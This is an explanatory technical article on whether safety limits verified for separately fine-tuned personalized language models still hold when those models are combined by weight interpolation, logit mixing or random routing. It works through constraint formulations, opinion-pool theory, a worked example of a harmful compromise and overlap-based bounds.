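# Safety constraints under weight interpolation and decoding-time mixing of personalized language models

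## How one provider serves many preferences by combining models

Personalized language models answer the same question differently depending on each user's preferences, such as technical detail, plain words or a warm tone. A company with millions of users cannot train a separate model for each of them. Researchers have therefore proposed training a few *component models*, one per preference, and combining them to suit each user. A *mixture* is any model or procedure that results from combining component models, or the rewards behind them, for one user. Combining models creates a safety problem because a provider can test its component models for harmful output, but its users talk to the mixtures.

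ChatGPT already offers "more" and "less" controls for warmth, enthusiasm, formatting and emojis, according to OpenAI's help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT*. These controls may only add instructions for a single model, so they are evidence that people want such settings, but not that ChatGPT merges models. Research systems merge models openly. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) describes a system with a shared library of models, each specialized for one reward. The system uses each user's choices between pairs of answers to estimate how much of each model that user should get, so users don't need to adjust sliders.

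### Rewards and the reference model

Given the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Multiplying the probabilities of a response's tokens gives the probability of the whole response. So for any prompt, the model defines a probability distribution over responses, and it answers by sampling from that distribution. Papers on reinforcement learning call the distribution a *policy*. The model's *weights* are the numerical parameters of the network that produces the distribution, and from here on the word never refers to a user's preferences.

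Developers usually shape the distribution in stages, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes in detail. The developer first fine-tunes a pretrained model on examples of good answers. The result serves here as the *reference model*, the shared starting point for everything that follows. People then compare pairs of its answers and mark the one they prefer. The developer fits a *reward model*, a second network that scores each answer, so that differences in score predict these choices. Under the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, an answer that scores one point higher wins about 73 percent of comparisons, and one that scores three points higher wins about 95 percent.

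Only differences in score between answers to the same prompt matter in this scheme. Adding ten points to every one of those scores changes no prediction, so a score of zero does not mean "acceptable". A reward model trained on comparisons can rank answers by harmlessness, but it does not on its own mark the point where harm begins, so somebody has to choose a judge and a threshold.

In the last stage the developer trains the language model to earn high reward, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

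$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here x is the prompt, y the response, π the model in training and π_ref the reference model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the logarithm of the ratio of π's probability for a response to π_ref's, averaged over π's responses. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as π comes to favor responses that π_ref rarely gives. The number β sets how strongly π is penalized for moving away from π_ref. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for this penalty. The reward model is accurate only for text resembling what it was trained on, and without the penalty the language model can collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

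This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\;\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The best distribution gives each response its reference probability multiplied by exp(reward / β), divided by Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one. *EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalization during text generation, includes a short derivation. At the best distribution, shifting a little probability from one response to another cannot improve the objective, so the reward minus β log(π/π_ref) must be the same for every response. Solving for π gives the exponential.

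Lowering β weakens the pull towards the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives a curt answer 90 percent of the time and a friendly one 10 percent, and the reward model scores the friendly answer two points higher. The probability of the friendly answer rises to about 45 percent with β = 1 and to about 86 percent with β = 0.5.

The formula is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) recounts that physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, that control theorists derived it in the 2000s, and that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

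The exponential in the formula is never zero for a finite reward, so a low reward makes a harmful response rarer but not impossible, unless the reference model already gave it zero probability. The formula also describes an ideal. Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which takes too much computation even to estimate well, and real training only approaches the optimum. A proof about mixtures that starts from this formula therefore applies to a provider's actual networks only to the extent that they are close to the ideal.

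### Why not train a model for every user

Each objective has its own reward model, and a user's taste is represented by a set of *preference coefficients*, non-negative numbers that sum to one and set how much each objective counts. The reward for that user is the sum of the separate rewards, each multiplied by its coefficient. In principle, a provider could run the whole training procedure on this combined reward to get a model for that user, but doing this for many users would take too many runs.

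*Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) uses three dimensions of preference, each with two opposite options: answers can suit a schoolchild or a doctoral student, be concise or exhaustive, and be friendly or unfriendly. Choosing one option from each dimension gives eight possible combinations, which six component models can cover, only two fewer models than combinations. The difference grows quickly because each new dimension doubles the number of combinations but adds only two components. With ten such dimensions, 20 components would cover 1,024 combinations.

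Graded preferences allow more combinations than yes-or-no choices. If users set coefficients in steps of one tenth, summing to one, three objectives allow 66 settings and five allow 1,001. Even this grid may be too coarse, since a small change in preference can require a markedly different model. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Rewarded soups* that retraining would require a network for practically every possible preference, whereas their method requires one training run per reward.

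A provider could also train a single model and describe the user's preferences in the prompt. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, object that prompts give poor control over the exact balance between objectives. They also note that a developer can list the objectives, often fewer than five, but that users' preferences are unbounded.

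### Ways of combining

A pharmacist might want answers that are expert, brief and friendly, and value all three qualities equally, so each preference coefficient is one third. The provider has a component model for each quality, all fine-tuned from the same reference model.

In *weight interpolation*, the provider averages each numerical parameter across the expert, brief and friendly models, weighted by the coefficients, and stores the results as one new network. The main advantage is that this network takes no more compute to run than any single component. But a neural network is not a linear function of its weights, and averaging two networks trained separately from scratch usually produces one that performs badly. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, call a shared pretrained starting point the most important condition for success. Fine-tuning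 from the same starting point changes the weights only a little, and corresponding parts of the networks keep corresponding roles.

*Logit mixing* leaves the component models unchanged and combines their predictions as they generate the answer. At each step, all three models compute probabilities for the next token. For each token, the system raises each model's probability to the power of that model's coefficient and multiplies the results. It then rescales these products to sum to one across all tokens. This amounts to taking a weighted average of the logits, the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities. With equal coefficients, a token with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 gets a product of about 0.26 before rescaling, compared with a plain average of 0.33. The components may differ in size, as Shi and colleagues demonstrate, but they must divide text into the same tokens,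 and the provider has to run all of them for every answer.

*Guidance by a personal reward plus a shared safety value function* leaves one language model unchanged and adjusts its choice of tokens as it generates a response. For the personal part, *PAD* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a personalized reward model to score the base model's most probable next tokens at each step, then adjusts their probabilities accordingly. A new user requires only a new set of preference numbers inside the reward model. For the safety part, a provider can use the method in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023), which trains a scorer to predict the reward of a finished response from an unfinished one. If the reward measures safety, the scorer is a *safety value function*. Mudgal and colleagues also combine scorers for several rewards during generation, and a provider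 could similarly add one safety score, identical for all users, to the pharmacist's personal score. However, the scorer predicts the reward for a response finished by the unsteered base model, whereas in the combined system the steered model finishes it.

*Random routing* is a simple baseline in which the provider draws one component model at random for each request, with probabilities set by the coefficients, and that model answers alone. The pharmacist gets an expert answer, or a brief one, or a friendly one, and only by luck an answer with all three qualities. This method personalizes poorly, but its safety is easy to calculate. The *harm rate* is the probability that a response is harmful, for a stated set of prompts and judge of harm. If the three components have harm rates of 1, 2 and 3 percent on single requests, random routing with equal coefficients has a harm rate of exactly 2 percent,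 and no coefficients can raise it above 3 percent.

### The setting nobody tested

Suppose the provider puts the expert model and the friendly model through the same harm test, which uses 2,000 prompts, one judge and a limit of 1 percent. The expert model scores 0.6 percent and the friendly model 0.8 percent, so both pass. A user then sets a slider halfway between the two models.

Under random routing, the expected harm rate is 0.7 percent, which can be calculated from the two models' test results. Weight interpolation produces a network with weights that neither tested model had, and its responses are not an average of theirs. Logit mixing also produces a new distribution, in which a response can be more probable than under either component because renormalization redistributes the probability lost where the components disagree. In both cases, the two components have been tested, but the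 mixture that answers the user has not. The mixture may be safer than both components, but their test results are not enough to determine whether it is.

Testing the mixtures as well would bring back much of the work that combining models was meant to avoid. Testing five components on 2,000 prompts requires 10,000 responses, while testing the 1,001 mixtures on the coarse grid requires about two million. The provider would have to repeat the mixture tests each time it updated a component, and the settings between grid points would remain untested. A provider therefore has good reason to want a guarantee that holds for every mixture whenever it holds for the components.

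### Personalisation within bounds

In *Personalisation within bounds*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) propose three tiers of rules that let users adjust a model freely within limits set by others. Tier One restricts material that is very likely illegal, such as terrorist content or threats of violence. The model provider must enforce these restrictions, and nobody may lift them. In Tier Two, the model provider, or the company that builds an application on the model, adds its own rules. In Tier Three, users can tailor whatever the other tiers leave open. No tier can override the one above it, so if the provider has ruled out advice on making bombs, no personal setting may allow it.

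The same group kept this ordering in a 2024 revision, *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment of Large Language Models to Individuals*, which gives users freedom within what is technically possible, legal and allowed by the provider's own policy. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025) proposes a similar arrangement, in which harmlessness is one of the universal values that set the bounds of personal preferences.

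A bound of this kind differs from a preference coefficient, but research on combining models often treats harmlessness as one objective among several. Shi and colleagues, for example, train separate components for helpfulness, harmlessness and humor. A user who puts all the weight on humor therefore removes the weight on harmlessness. Under the three tiers, the provider should either not offer that setting or enforce the limit by some means other than the coefficients. In 2023, Kirk and colleagues called their restrictions normative ambitions and left open whether they were technically feasible.

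In their closing discussion, Rame and colleagues endorse personalization within boundaries "potentially set by weights fine-tuned on diverse and carefully inspected rewards." The provider would inspect the rewards used to train the components and rely on interpolation to keep every mixture in the space between those components. They offer this as a possibility, and their main experiments measure how much reward the mixtures earn on tasks such as summarization and image captioning. Those experiments do not test whether a mixture violates a limit that all its components satisfy.

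## State the guarantee and check whether it can carry over

A provider that wants the safety of its component models to extend to every mixture must first state exactly what it has established about the components. For example, "at most 1 percent harmful" could describe an average over many prompts or each prompt separately, and it could cover every response a model might give or only the few thousand that somebody checked. For random routing and logit mixing, which of these guarantees carry over can be worked out with simple algebra. The same algebra doesn't work for weight interpolation, because the merged network depends on the components' weights and not only on their output probabilities.

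### What a provider may have established

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) limited a model's average harmfulness in *Safe RLHF*, and several later methods build on that limit. The team trained a reward model on crowdworkers' rankings of answers by helpfulness and a *cost model* on their rankings of the same answers by harmlessness. The crowdworkers also labeled each answer safe or unsafe, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The cost model learns from these labels to score unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below it, so zero marks where harm begins, which cannot be determined from rankings alone.

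Dai and colleagues first write their goal as a limit on every response: nothing the model generates may cost more than zero. They then note that reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this, and they limit the average instead. The result is an *expected-cost constraint*:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[\,r(x,y)\,]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[\,c(x,y)\,]\le -d$$

In this formula, r is the reward for helpfulness, c is the cost, and d is a margin that the developer chooses. Both averages are taken over prompts and the model's responses to them. To enforce the limit, the training procedure multiplies the cost by a number λ and subtracts the result from the reward. It raises λ when the average cost is above the limit and lowers λ when it is below.

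A model can meet a limit on average harm and still give many harmful answers. If positive scores mean harm, and 90 percent of a model's answers score −4 while 10 percent score +10, the average is −2.6, which is below zero even though one answer in ten is harmful. With non-negative scores, safe answers can no longer offset harmful ones, but the average limits the frequency of harm only loosely. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) proves that if the average may be as high as μ, the share of cases scoring above a threshold τ can be anything below μ/τ. An average limit of 0.05 therefore allows nearly 10 percent of cases to score above 0.5. The paper's fine-tuning method limits this share directly. In the main experiments, the target is that no more than 5 percent of a set of safety examples get noticeably worse than they were under the starting model.

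If the judge scores harmful responses 1 and harmless ones 0, the average cost is the harm rate. A limit on the harm rate is therefore an expected-cost constraint, so any way of combining models that preserves all such constraints also preserves this limit.

Safe RLHF trains a model to stay within a cost limit but gives no probability that the finished model will meet it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) adds a probabilistic guarantee. Its procedure splits the data in two, trains a candidate model on one part under a stricter limit, and uses the other part to compute an upper confidence bound on the candidate's average cost. If the bound is within the original limit, the procedure returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". The probability that it returns a model that breaks the limit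 is at most δ, which the developer chooses (say, 5 percent). The standard version uses a t-test, so this holds approximately, for large samples. The guarantee covers only the average cost of the one network that passed the test.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the new model's whole distribution of cost with the reference model's. Ideally, the new model would exceed any given cost level no more often than the reference model does, which is called first-order stochastic dominance. Training uses a softer measure that adds up the gaps between the two distributions, which pushes the model towards dominance but doesn't guarantee it.

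All of these limits average over prompts. A harm rate of 1 percent over 2,000 prompts could come from 20 prompts that always produce harm. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) instead consider the probability of a harmful response for one fixed prompt and one fixed judge. Computing this exactly would require examining every possible response, so they derive upper and lower bounds from samples and a targeted search for harmful continuations. When they sampled from the same model on one prompt, they found no harmful responses at temperature 0.7 and four at 1.0 (temperature controls how evenly a model spreads its choices among tokens). Such a bound therefore applies to a model together with its sampling settings.

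The strictest option is a *hard constraint*, which gives certain responses zero probability. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) try to enforce one during generation in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*. Their system subtracts a penalty for each token from a safety budget, and assigns an infinite penalty to any continuation once the budget runs out. Their proof of safety applies to an exact solution of this problem. Their practical version approximates that solution, and reached a safety rate of 91.04 percent on one model and 100 percent on another.

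Ordinary fine-tuning makes harmful responses rarer but leaves their probability above zero, which *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) calls support-preserving. A provider that wants a response to have zero probability has to add a separate mechanism, such as blocking listed outputs.

Most providers have only a test result, which is a count of harmful responses from one model on one set of prompts, as scored by one judge. With a margin for sampling error, the count supports a claim about the harm rate. It cannot establish a hard constraint, because a harmful response that did not appear in the test may still be possible.

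### Random routing preserves averages

Random routing takes a weighted average of the components' response probabilities, so the rule for its harm rate holds for every other average over responses too. If component i has preference coefficient w_i and expected cost C_i, then

$$C_{\text{routing}}=\sum_i w_i\,C_i\;\le\;\max_i C_i$$

If every component meets an expected-cost constraint, so does every routed mixture. The same holds for constraints on the share of costs above a threshold and for stochastic dominance over a common reference model.

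Researchers in constrained reinforcement learning have long relied on this fact. *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (2019) defines a mixed policy as choosing one policy at random before acting and following it for the whole episode. *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (2019) uses such mixtures because their expected cost is the weighted average of the individual policies' expected costs, which makes the optimization problem convex. *Double Duality* (2024) credits the construction to a 1999 book by Altman.

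The guarantee depends on using the drawn component for the entire episode. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (2024) points out that expected return is neither convex nor concave in the policy itself, so blending policies step by step has no comparable guarantee. A provider that draws a new component for each token is not doing random routing in this sense. Even drawing a new component for each message in a chat may break the guarantee, because each component then has to continue a conversation that another component wrote, and its harm rate on such conversations may differ from the one the provider measured.

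The coefficients must also not depend on the prompt, unless the guarantee holds for each prompt separately. Suppose half of all questions are medical and half legal. The expert model answers 2 percent of the medical questions harmfully and none of the legal ones, and the friendly model does the reverse. Both have an average harm rate of 1 percent. If users choose the expert model for medical questions and the friendly one for legal questions, the harm rate rises to 2 percent. Personalization can produce this pattern because people who want a certain style often ask about certain subjects. A bound of 2 percent on each prompt would still hold in this case.

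Some limits fail even with fixed coefficients. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues also consider measures that concentrate on the worst outcomes, such as the average cost of the worst 10 percent of responses. Suppose one model's responses all cost 1, while another's cost 10 in 1 percent of cases and 0 otherwise. The worst tenth averages 1 for both. If a router sends half of the requests to each model, the worst tenth averages 1.45, because it contains the few responses that cost 10 and many that cost 1. A provider that promises a limit on the worst outcomes therefore has to check it on the routed system.

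Confidence also falls when several guarantees must hold at once. If each of five components meets its limit with 95 percent confidence, the confidence that all five do may be as low as 75 percent. Setting δ to 1 percent for each component restores 95 percent confidence for the whole set.

### Logit mixing preserves zeros

Statisticians studied both ways of combining long before language models, as methods for merging the forecasts of several experts. Applied to whole responses, random routing is what they call a *linear opinion pool*, and logit mixing is a *logarithmic opinion pool*. (Real systems mix one token at a time, which gives a somewhat different distribution.)

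In logit mixing, if any component with a positive coefficient gives a response probability zero, the mixture does too, because a product with one zero factor is zero. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls this the veto effect and notes that the linear pool lacks it. Logit mixing is thus stricter than routing on this point, because routing excludes a response only if every component in use excludes it.

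In a product with sliders, the user can remove the veto by setting the vetoing component's coefficient to zero. If the components together exclude every response, the mixture is undefined. A very small probability also does not veto a response. For example, if a safety component gives a harmful response a probability of one in a million and has a coefficient of 0.1, it multiplies that response's score by only about 0.25.

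In a logarithmic pool, removing a set of outcomes from every expert's forecast before pooling gives the same result as removing them afterwards, as *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) describes. A provider that mixes whole-response probabilities this way can therefore apply one blocklist to the mixture, with the same effect as applying it to each component.

### A harmful compromise

The situation is very different for probabilities above zero. The example in this part and the bound after it are calculations from the definitions, not experimental results.

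Suppose the pharmacist asks for the maximum dose of a drug, and only three responses are possible. A is a full technical account with all the exceptions. B is one line that refers the reader to the product leaflet. C gives only the figure, and omitting the exceptions could injure a patient, so the judge counts C as harmful. The reference model gives each response a probability of one third, and β is 1. The reward for expertise is 10 for A, 0 for B and 7 for C. The reward for brevity is 0 for A, 10 for B and 7 for C.

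The formula for the best distribution gives responses A, B and C probabilities under the expert component in proportion to e^10, e^0 and e^7, or about 22,026 to 1 to 1,097. C's probability is therefore 1,097 out of 23,124, or 4.7 percent. The brief component swaps the probabilities of A and B and also gives C 4.7 percent, so both components pass a test with a 5 percent limit.

For the equal mixture, take the square root of the product of the two probabilities for each response. The results are in proportion to e^5, e^5 and e^7, or 148 to 148 to 1,097. C now has a probability of 78.7 percent. Other coefficients give the following figures:

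| Coefficient on the expert component | A | B | C (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.7% | 10.7% | 78.7% |
| 0.6 | 25.9% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| 0.7 | 49.5% | 0.9% | 49.5% |
| 0.8 | 73.0% | 0.2% | 26.8% |
| 0.9 | 88.1% | under 0.1% | 11.9% |
| 1.0 | 95.3% | under 0.1% | 4.7% |

Random routing would give C 4.7 percent in every row. Under logit mixing, even a coefficient of 0.99 gives 5.2 percent, which is over the limit.

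C wins because both components rank it a close second, while each ranks the other's favorite far behind. Averaging the rewards gives 5 for A, 5 for B and 7 for C. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) recalls that, in general, the logarithmic pool is the distribution with the smallest average KL divergence to the components. That divergence heavily penalizes putting probability on a response that a component almost never gives, which applies to A and B but not to C.

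Shi and colleagues show that, for ideally trained components, logit mixing recovers the model that training on the combined reward would produce, so the result is not a flaw in the shortcut. A provider that trained a separate model for this pharmacist would get the same 78.7 percent. Shi and colleagues use a similar example, in which a different response scores highest on each of two rewards and a third response scores highest on their average. In their example, this third response is the compromise the user wants. If training has no penalty for leaving the reference model, each component always gives the response that scores highest on its own reward, so nobody can tell from the components which response is the good compromise. The penalty keeps some probability on the other responses, which makes the compromise recoverable whether or not it is harmless.

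Training each component with Safe RLHF changes nothing in this example. Both components already meet a 5 percent limit, so the multiplier λ that penalizes harm stays at zero, and the mixture's penalty is also zero. Bringing C down to 5 percent in the equal mixture would require a penalty of about 4.3. The right multiplier depends on the reward it has to offset, and mixing changes that reward.

A stricter limit on the components' harm rates does not solve the problem either. With β at 0.5, each component follows its own reward more closely and gives C a probability of only 0.25 percent. Both components look much safer than before, but their equal mixture is worse, giving C 96.5 percent. Lowering β further can bring the components' harm rates as close to zero as one likes while the mixture's approaches 100 percent, so no limit on the components' rates, short of zero, is enough by itself.

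### What the theory of opinion pools adds

The example needs at least three responses. With only two outcomes, harmful and harmless, the logarithmic pool averages the logarithms of the odds, as *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) shows, so its harm rate always lies between those of the components. The pool can also be much safer than routing. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* considers two experts who assign an outcome probabilities of 0.1 percent and 50 percent. Their equal logarithmic pool is about 3 percent, while the plain average is 25 percent. The pharmacist's case goes wrong because the components disagree about which harmless response to give. Those responses lose probability in the product, and C, on which the components agree, gains it when the system rescales.

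Statisticians call this a failure of the marginalization property. A pooling method has this property if pooling the experts' full distributions gives an event the same probability as pooling only their probabilities for that event. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) states that linear pooling has the property and logarithmic pooling does not.

*Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) explains a theorem from the early 1980s that applies when there are more than two possible outcomes and the pooling rule must return the experts' common opinion whenever they fully agree. Under these conditions, linear pools are the only rules for which the pooled probability of every event depends solely on the experts' probabilities for that event. So among rules that combine output distributions, only random routing lets a provider calculate the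 mixture's harm rate from the components' harm rates for any definition of harm.

Dietrich and List doubt that this requirement is reasonable for every event. They see no reason why a group's probability for "snow or wind" should ignore what its members think about snow and wind separately, and they consider geometric averages better at using the evidence behind people's opinions. "Harmful" is a composite event, like "snow or wind". But the requirement still fits the provider's purpose, which is to preserve a guarantee about one event rather than to learn a fact from experts.

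*Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (Pennock and Wellman, 2013) reports a proof that no pooling rule has both the marginalization property and the property that removing outcomes before or after pooling gives the same result, unless the rule ignores agreement among the experts or always follows one of them. Random routing has the first property, so its harm rate can be predicted from the rates of the individual models, while logit mixing has the second, so a blocklist has exactly the same effect whether it is applied before or after mixing.

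### A bound from overlap

The components' harm rates do still limit the mixture's harm rate if one also knows how far the components agree. For a given prompt, let p_i(y) be the probability that component i gives response y, and h_i its harm rate. The *overlap* is the sum that logit mixing divides by when it rescales:

$$O=\sum_{y}\prod_i p_i(y)^{w_i}$$

It is 1 when the components agree fully and near 0 when they favor different responses. The mixture's harm rate is the harmful part of this sum divided by the whole. Hölder's inequality bounds the harmful part. For exponents that add up to one, a sum of products of powers is never larger than the corresponding product of sums:

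$$h_{\text{mix}}=\frac{1}{O}\sum_{y\ \text{harmful}}\;\prod_i p_i(y)^{w_i}\;\le\;\frac{1}{O}\prod_i\Big(\sum_{y\ \text{harmful}}p_i(y)\Big)^{w_i}=\frac{\prod_i h_i^{\,w_i}}{O}$$

The bound is the product of the components' harm rates, each raised to its coefficient, divided by the overlap. In the pharmacist's case, the product is 0.0474 and the overlap of the equal mixture is 0.060, which gives 78.7 percent. The bound equals the true rate there because only one response is harmful. When several responses are harmful and the components favor different ones, the true rate is lower than the bound.

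If every component has a harm rate of 1 percent, the mixture's harm rate is guaranteed to be at most 1.1 percent when the overlap is 0.9, 2 percent when it is 0.5, and 10 percent when it is 0.1. At an overlap of 0.01 the bound is 100 percent, which is no guarantee at all. The guarantee therefore nearly carries over for components that largely agree, but it fails for those that differ strongly, which are the ones that give users a real choice. The bound also has to be calculated separately for each prompt, because the average overlap can be high even if the components disagree most on the dangerous prompts.

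*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) gives a bound of the same form for a different rule. The rule combines several models, some of which may be malicious, by taking the median probability they give each output. If a majority of the models are safe, the risk is at most the sum of the safe models' risks divided by those models' overlap. The overlap is the sum, over all outputs, of the lowest probability any safe model gives that output.

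Their practical algorithm avoids the division by sometimes declining to answer. If it were set to rely on one of the pharmacist's two components and make a single attempt, it would decline 95 percent of the time. Nearly all the answers it did give would be C, but the overall probability of C would stay at 4.7 percent. Logit mixing would have a similar guarantee if it declined whenever the components failed to agree, instead of rescaling. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) argues that consensus sampling is not robust or practical enough for deployment, and proposes a variant that tries to identify the unsafe models.

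How large is the overlap likely to be? Kalai and colleagues warn that even benign language models may have very little. Components fine-tuned from one reference model should do better, and the KL characterization gives a way to check. Because the logit mixture has the smallest possible average divergence to the components, the reference model's average divergence to them cannot be smaller. It follows that

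$$O\;\ge\;\exp\!\Big(-\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,p_i)\Big)$$

A provider can estimate the right-hand side from responses that the reference model generates. The training penalty can't be used for this because it measures the divergence in the opposite direction. If the average divergence is 1, mixing multiplies the bound on the harm rate by at most 2.7. The factor is 20 at a divergence of 3 and 148 at 5, which would raise a 1 percent bound above 100 percent and make it meaningless.

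The bound also loosens as responses get longer. Suppose two components have an overlap of 0.99 at each of 300 tokens, independently of what came before. Their overlap on the whole response is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 0.05. If each component violates the constraint in 1 percent of responses, the bound is about 20 percent, even though the two models are nearly indistinguishable at any single token.

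## Interpolating the weights of per-preference models

The algebra of response probabilities does not cover weight interpolation. A guarantee for interpolated models would have to be based on how a network's behavior changes as its weights move in a straight line from one component model to another.

### The Rewarded Soups recipe

Rame and colleagues fine-tune one network for each reward from the same initial weights, then average the fine-tuned weights. If the pharmacist's three components have weights θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃, the combined network has weights a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃. The *interpolation coefficients* a₁, a₂ and a₃ are non-negative and sum to one, and the provider has to choose them for each user.

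The simplest choice is to set the interpolation coefficients equal to the user's preference coefficients. Alternatively, the provider can draw many sets of coefficients at random, run each resulting network on validation data, and keep the one with the highest user reward. In an image-captioning experiment, Rame and colleagues found both approaches close to optimal. The search requires generating and scoring answers, but no further training. A provider could score the same answers for harm and discard unsafe networks, but the method selects only on the user's reward, so it will favor unguarded answers if that reward does.

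### When a safety limit would survive

Rame and colleagues state the assumption behind their method as Working Hypothesis 1:

$$R_k\Big(\sum_i a_i\,\theta_i\Big)\;\ge\;\sum_i a_i\,R_k(\theta_i)\qquad\text{for every reward }k$$

R_k(θ) is the average reward of type k that a network with weights θ receives. The hypothesis is that an interpolated network always scores at least as well as the average of its components' scores, weighted by the interpolation coefficients. This is the paper's version of *linear mode connectivity*, the finding that models fine-tuned from the same starting point can be interpolated without performance falling below the interpolated scores. It is a working hypothesis because the paper tests it by experiment and does not derive it for real networks.

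If the hypothesis held for a safety score S and every component scored at least s, the mixture would score at least the average of the components' scores, and therefore at least s. If S is one minus the harm rate, the mixture's harm rate could not exceed the average of the components' rates, which is the rate that random routing achieves. An equal mixture of an expert model with a harm rate of 0.6 percent and a friendly model with a rate of 0.8 percent would have a rate of at most 0.7 percent.

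A shared limit needs less than this. It is enough that the safety score of a mixture never falls below that of the worst component:

$$S\Big(\sum_i a_i\,\theta_i\Big)\;\ge\;\min_i S(\theta_i)$$

In the example, the harm rate may then rise to 0.8 percent anywhere on the path and still meet a limit of 1 percent. A small violation would also be tolerable if its size were known. If the harm rate of the mixtures never exceeds that of the worse component by more than 0.2 percentage points, a provider can hold its components to 0.8 percent and promise 1 percent for the mixtures.

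Papers on merging use the same name for both conditions. *Model Merging* (2026) measures a *loss barrier*, which is how far the loss (a training error) rises above the average of the two endpoints. In *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026), a barrier exists only where the loss exceeds that of the worse endpoint. If two models have losses of 1.0 and 2.0 and the model halfway between them has a loss of 1.8, the first definition gives a barrier of 0.3 and the second gives none. Song and Zheng also count models as connected if the barrier stays under a small threshold. A provider relying on a published finding of connectivity therefore has to check which definition the paper used and, above all, what it measured. Low loss on ordinary text is weak evidence about harm, because a rise in the harm rate from 1 to 3 percent would hardly affect the average loss over all text.

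The condition has to hold for every combination the provider offers, so checking the paths between pairs is also not enough when there are more than two components. Every mixture of two of the pharmacist's three components could be safe while a mixture of all three was not.

### Why nearby weights should behave well

The theoretical case for interpolation starts from a simplified reward. Rame and colleagues assume that each reward falls with the squared distance from its best weights θ_i:

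$$R_i(\theta)=R_i(\theta_i)-\eta_i\,\lVert\theta-\theta_i\rVert^2$$

The reward's curvature, η_i, determines how quickly the score drops as the weights move away from the optimum. If a safety score has this form, the weights that score at least a given value fill a ball around the safest point. A ball is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, so every mixture of safe components is safe. If the curvature differs by direction, the region is an ellipsoid, which is also convex, so the same argument holds.

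Rame and colleagues justify the assumption by noting that any smooth function looks quadratic over a small enough region. For safety, the function must also curve downward. This is plausible for the rewards used in training, because each component lies near the maximum of its own reward. But a provider's harm test may have no maximum near the components if nobody trained them on it.

Suppose fine-tuning taught the expert model to refuse dangerous requests by recognizing their topic, and the friendly model by recognizing their wording. Averaging the two networks halves both changes, so the averaged model may not reliably recognize either the topic or the wording. The safety score would then be high for the two original models and low between them, so the region of safe weights would not be convex. The quadratic theory does not rule this out for a score that the components were not trained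 to maximize.

Their Lemma 3 concerns how good the mixtures are. It compares the best interpolated network with the best network of any kind for a user with two rewards. Let w be the preference coefficient on one of them, and let M be the largest ratio between the two rewards' curvatures in any direction. Suppose each component would lose the same amount Δ of its own reward if the other component replaced it. The shortfall from interpolating is then at most

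$$\frac{w^2(1-w)^2(M-1)^2}{w(1-w)(M-1)^2+M}\;\Delta$$

With equal preferences, the bound is zero when the curvatures match (M = 1). It grows to about 3 percent of Δ when M is 2, to 17 percent when M is 10, and towards 25 percent as M grows further. The bound loosens because interpolation applies one coefficient to every parameter, while the best compromise may be closer to one model in some directions and closer to the other in the rest. The lemma is a reason to trust interpolation less when one reward is for safety and the others are for something very different, although a mixture that falls short in reward can still be harmless.

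Lemma 4 comes closer to a safety guarantee. It shows that an interpolated network makes nearly the same predictions as an average of its components' predictions, with an error that shrinks with the square of the distance between their weights. If this approximation were accurate for the probabilities of whole responses, interpolation would preserve a harm limit just as random routing does.

The approximation must be much more accurate for safety than for style. Suppose moving from one component to the other changes the probability of a friendly answer by 10 percentage points, and the error is roughly the square of this change, or 1 point. A user would not notice a 1-point error in friendliness, but the same error in the harm rate would use up an entire 1 percent limit.

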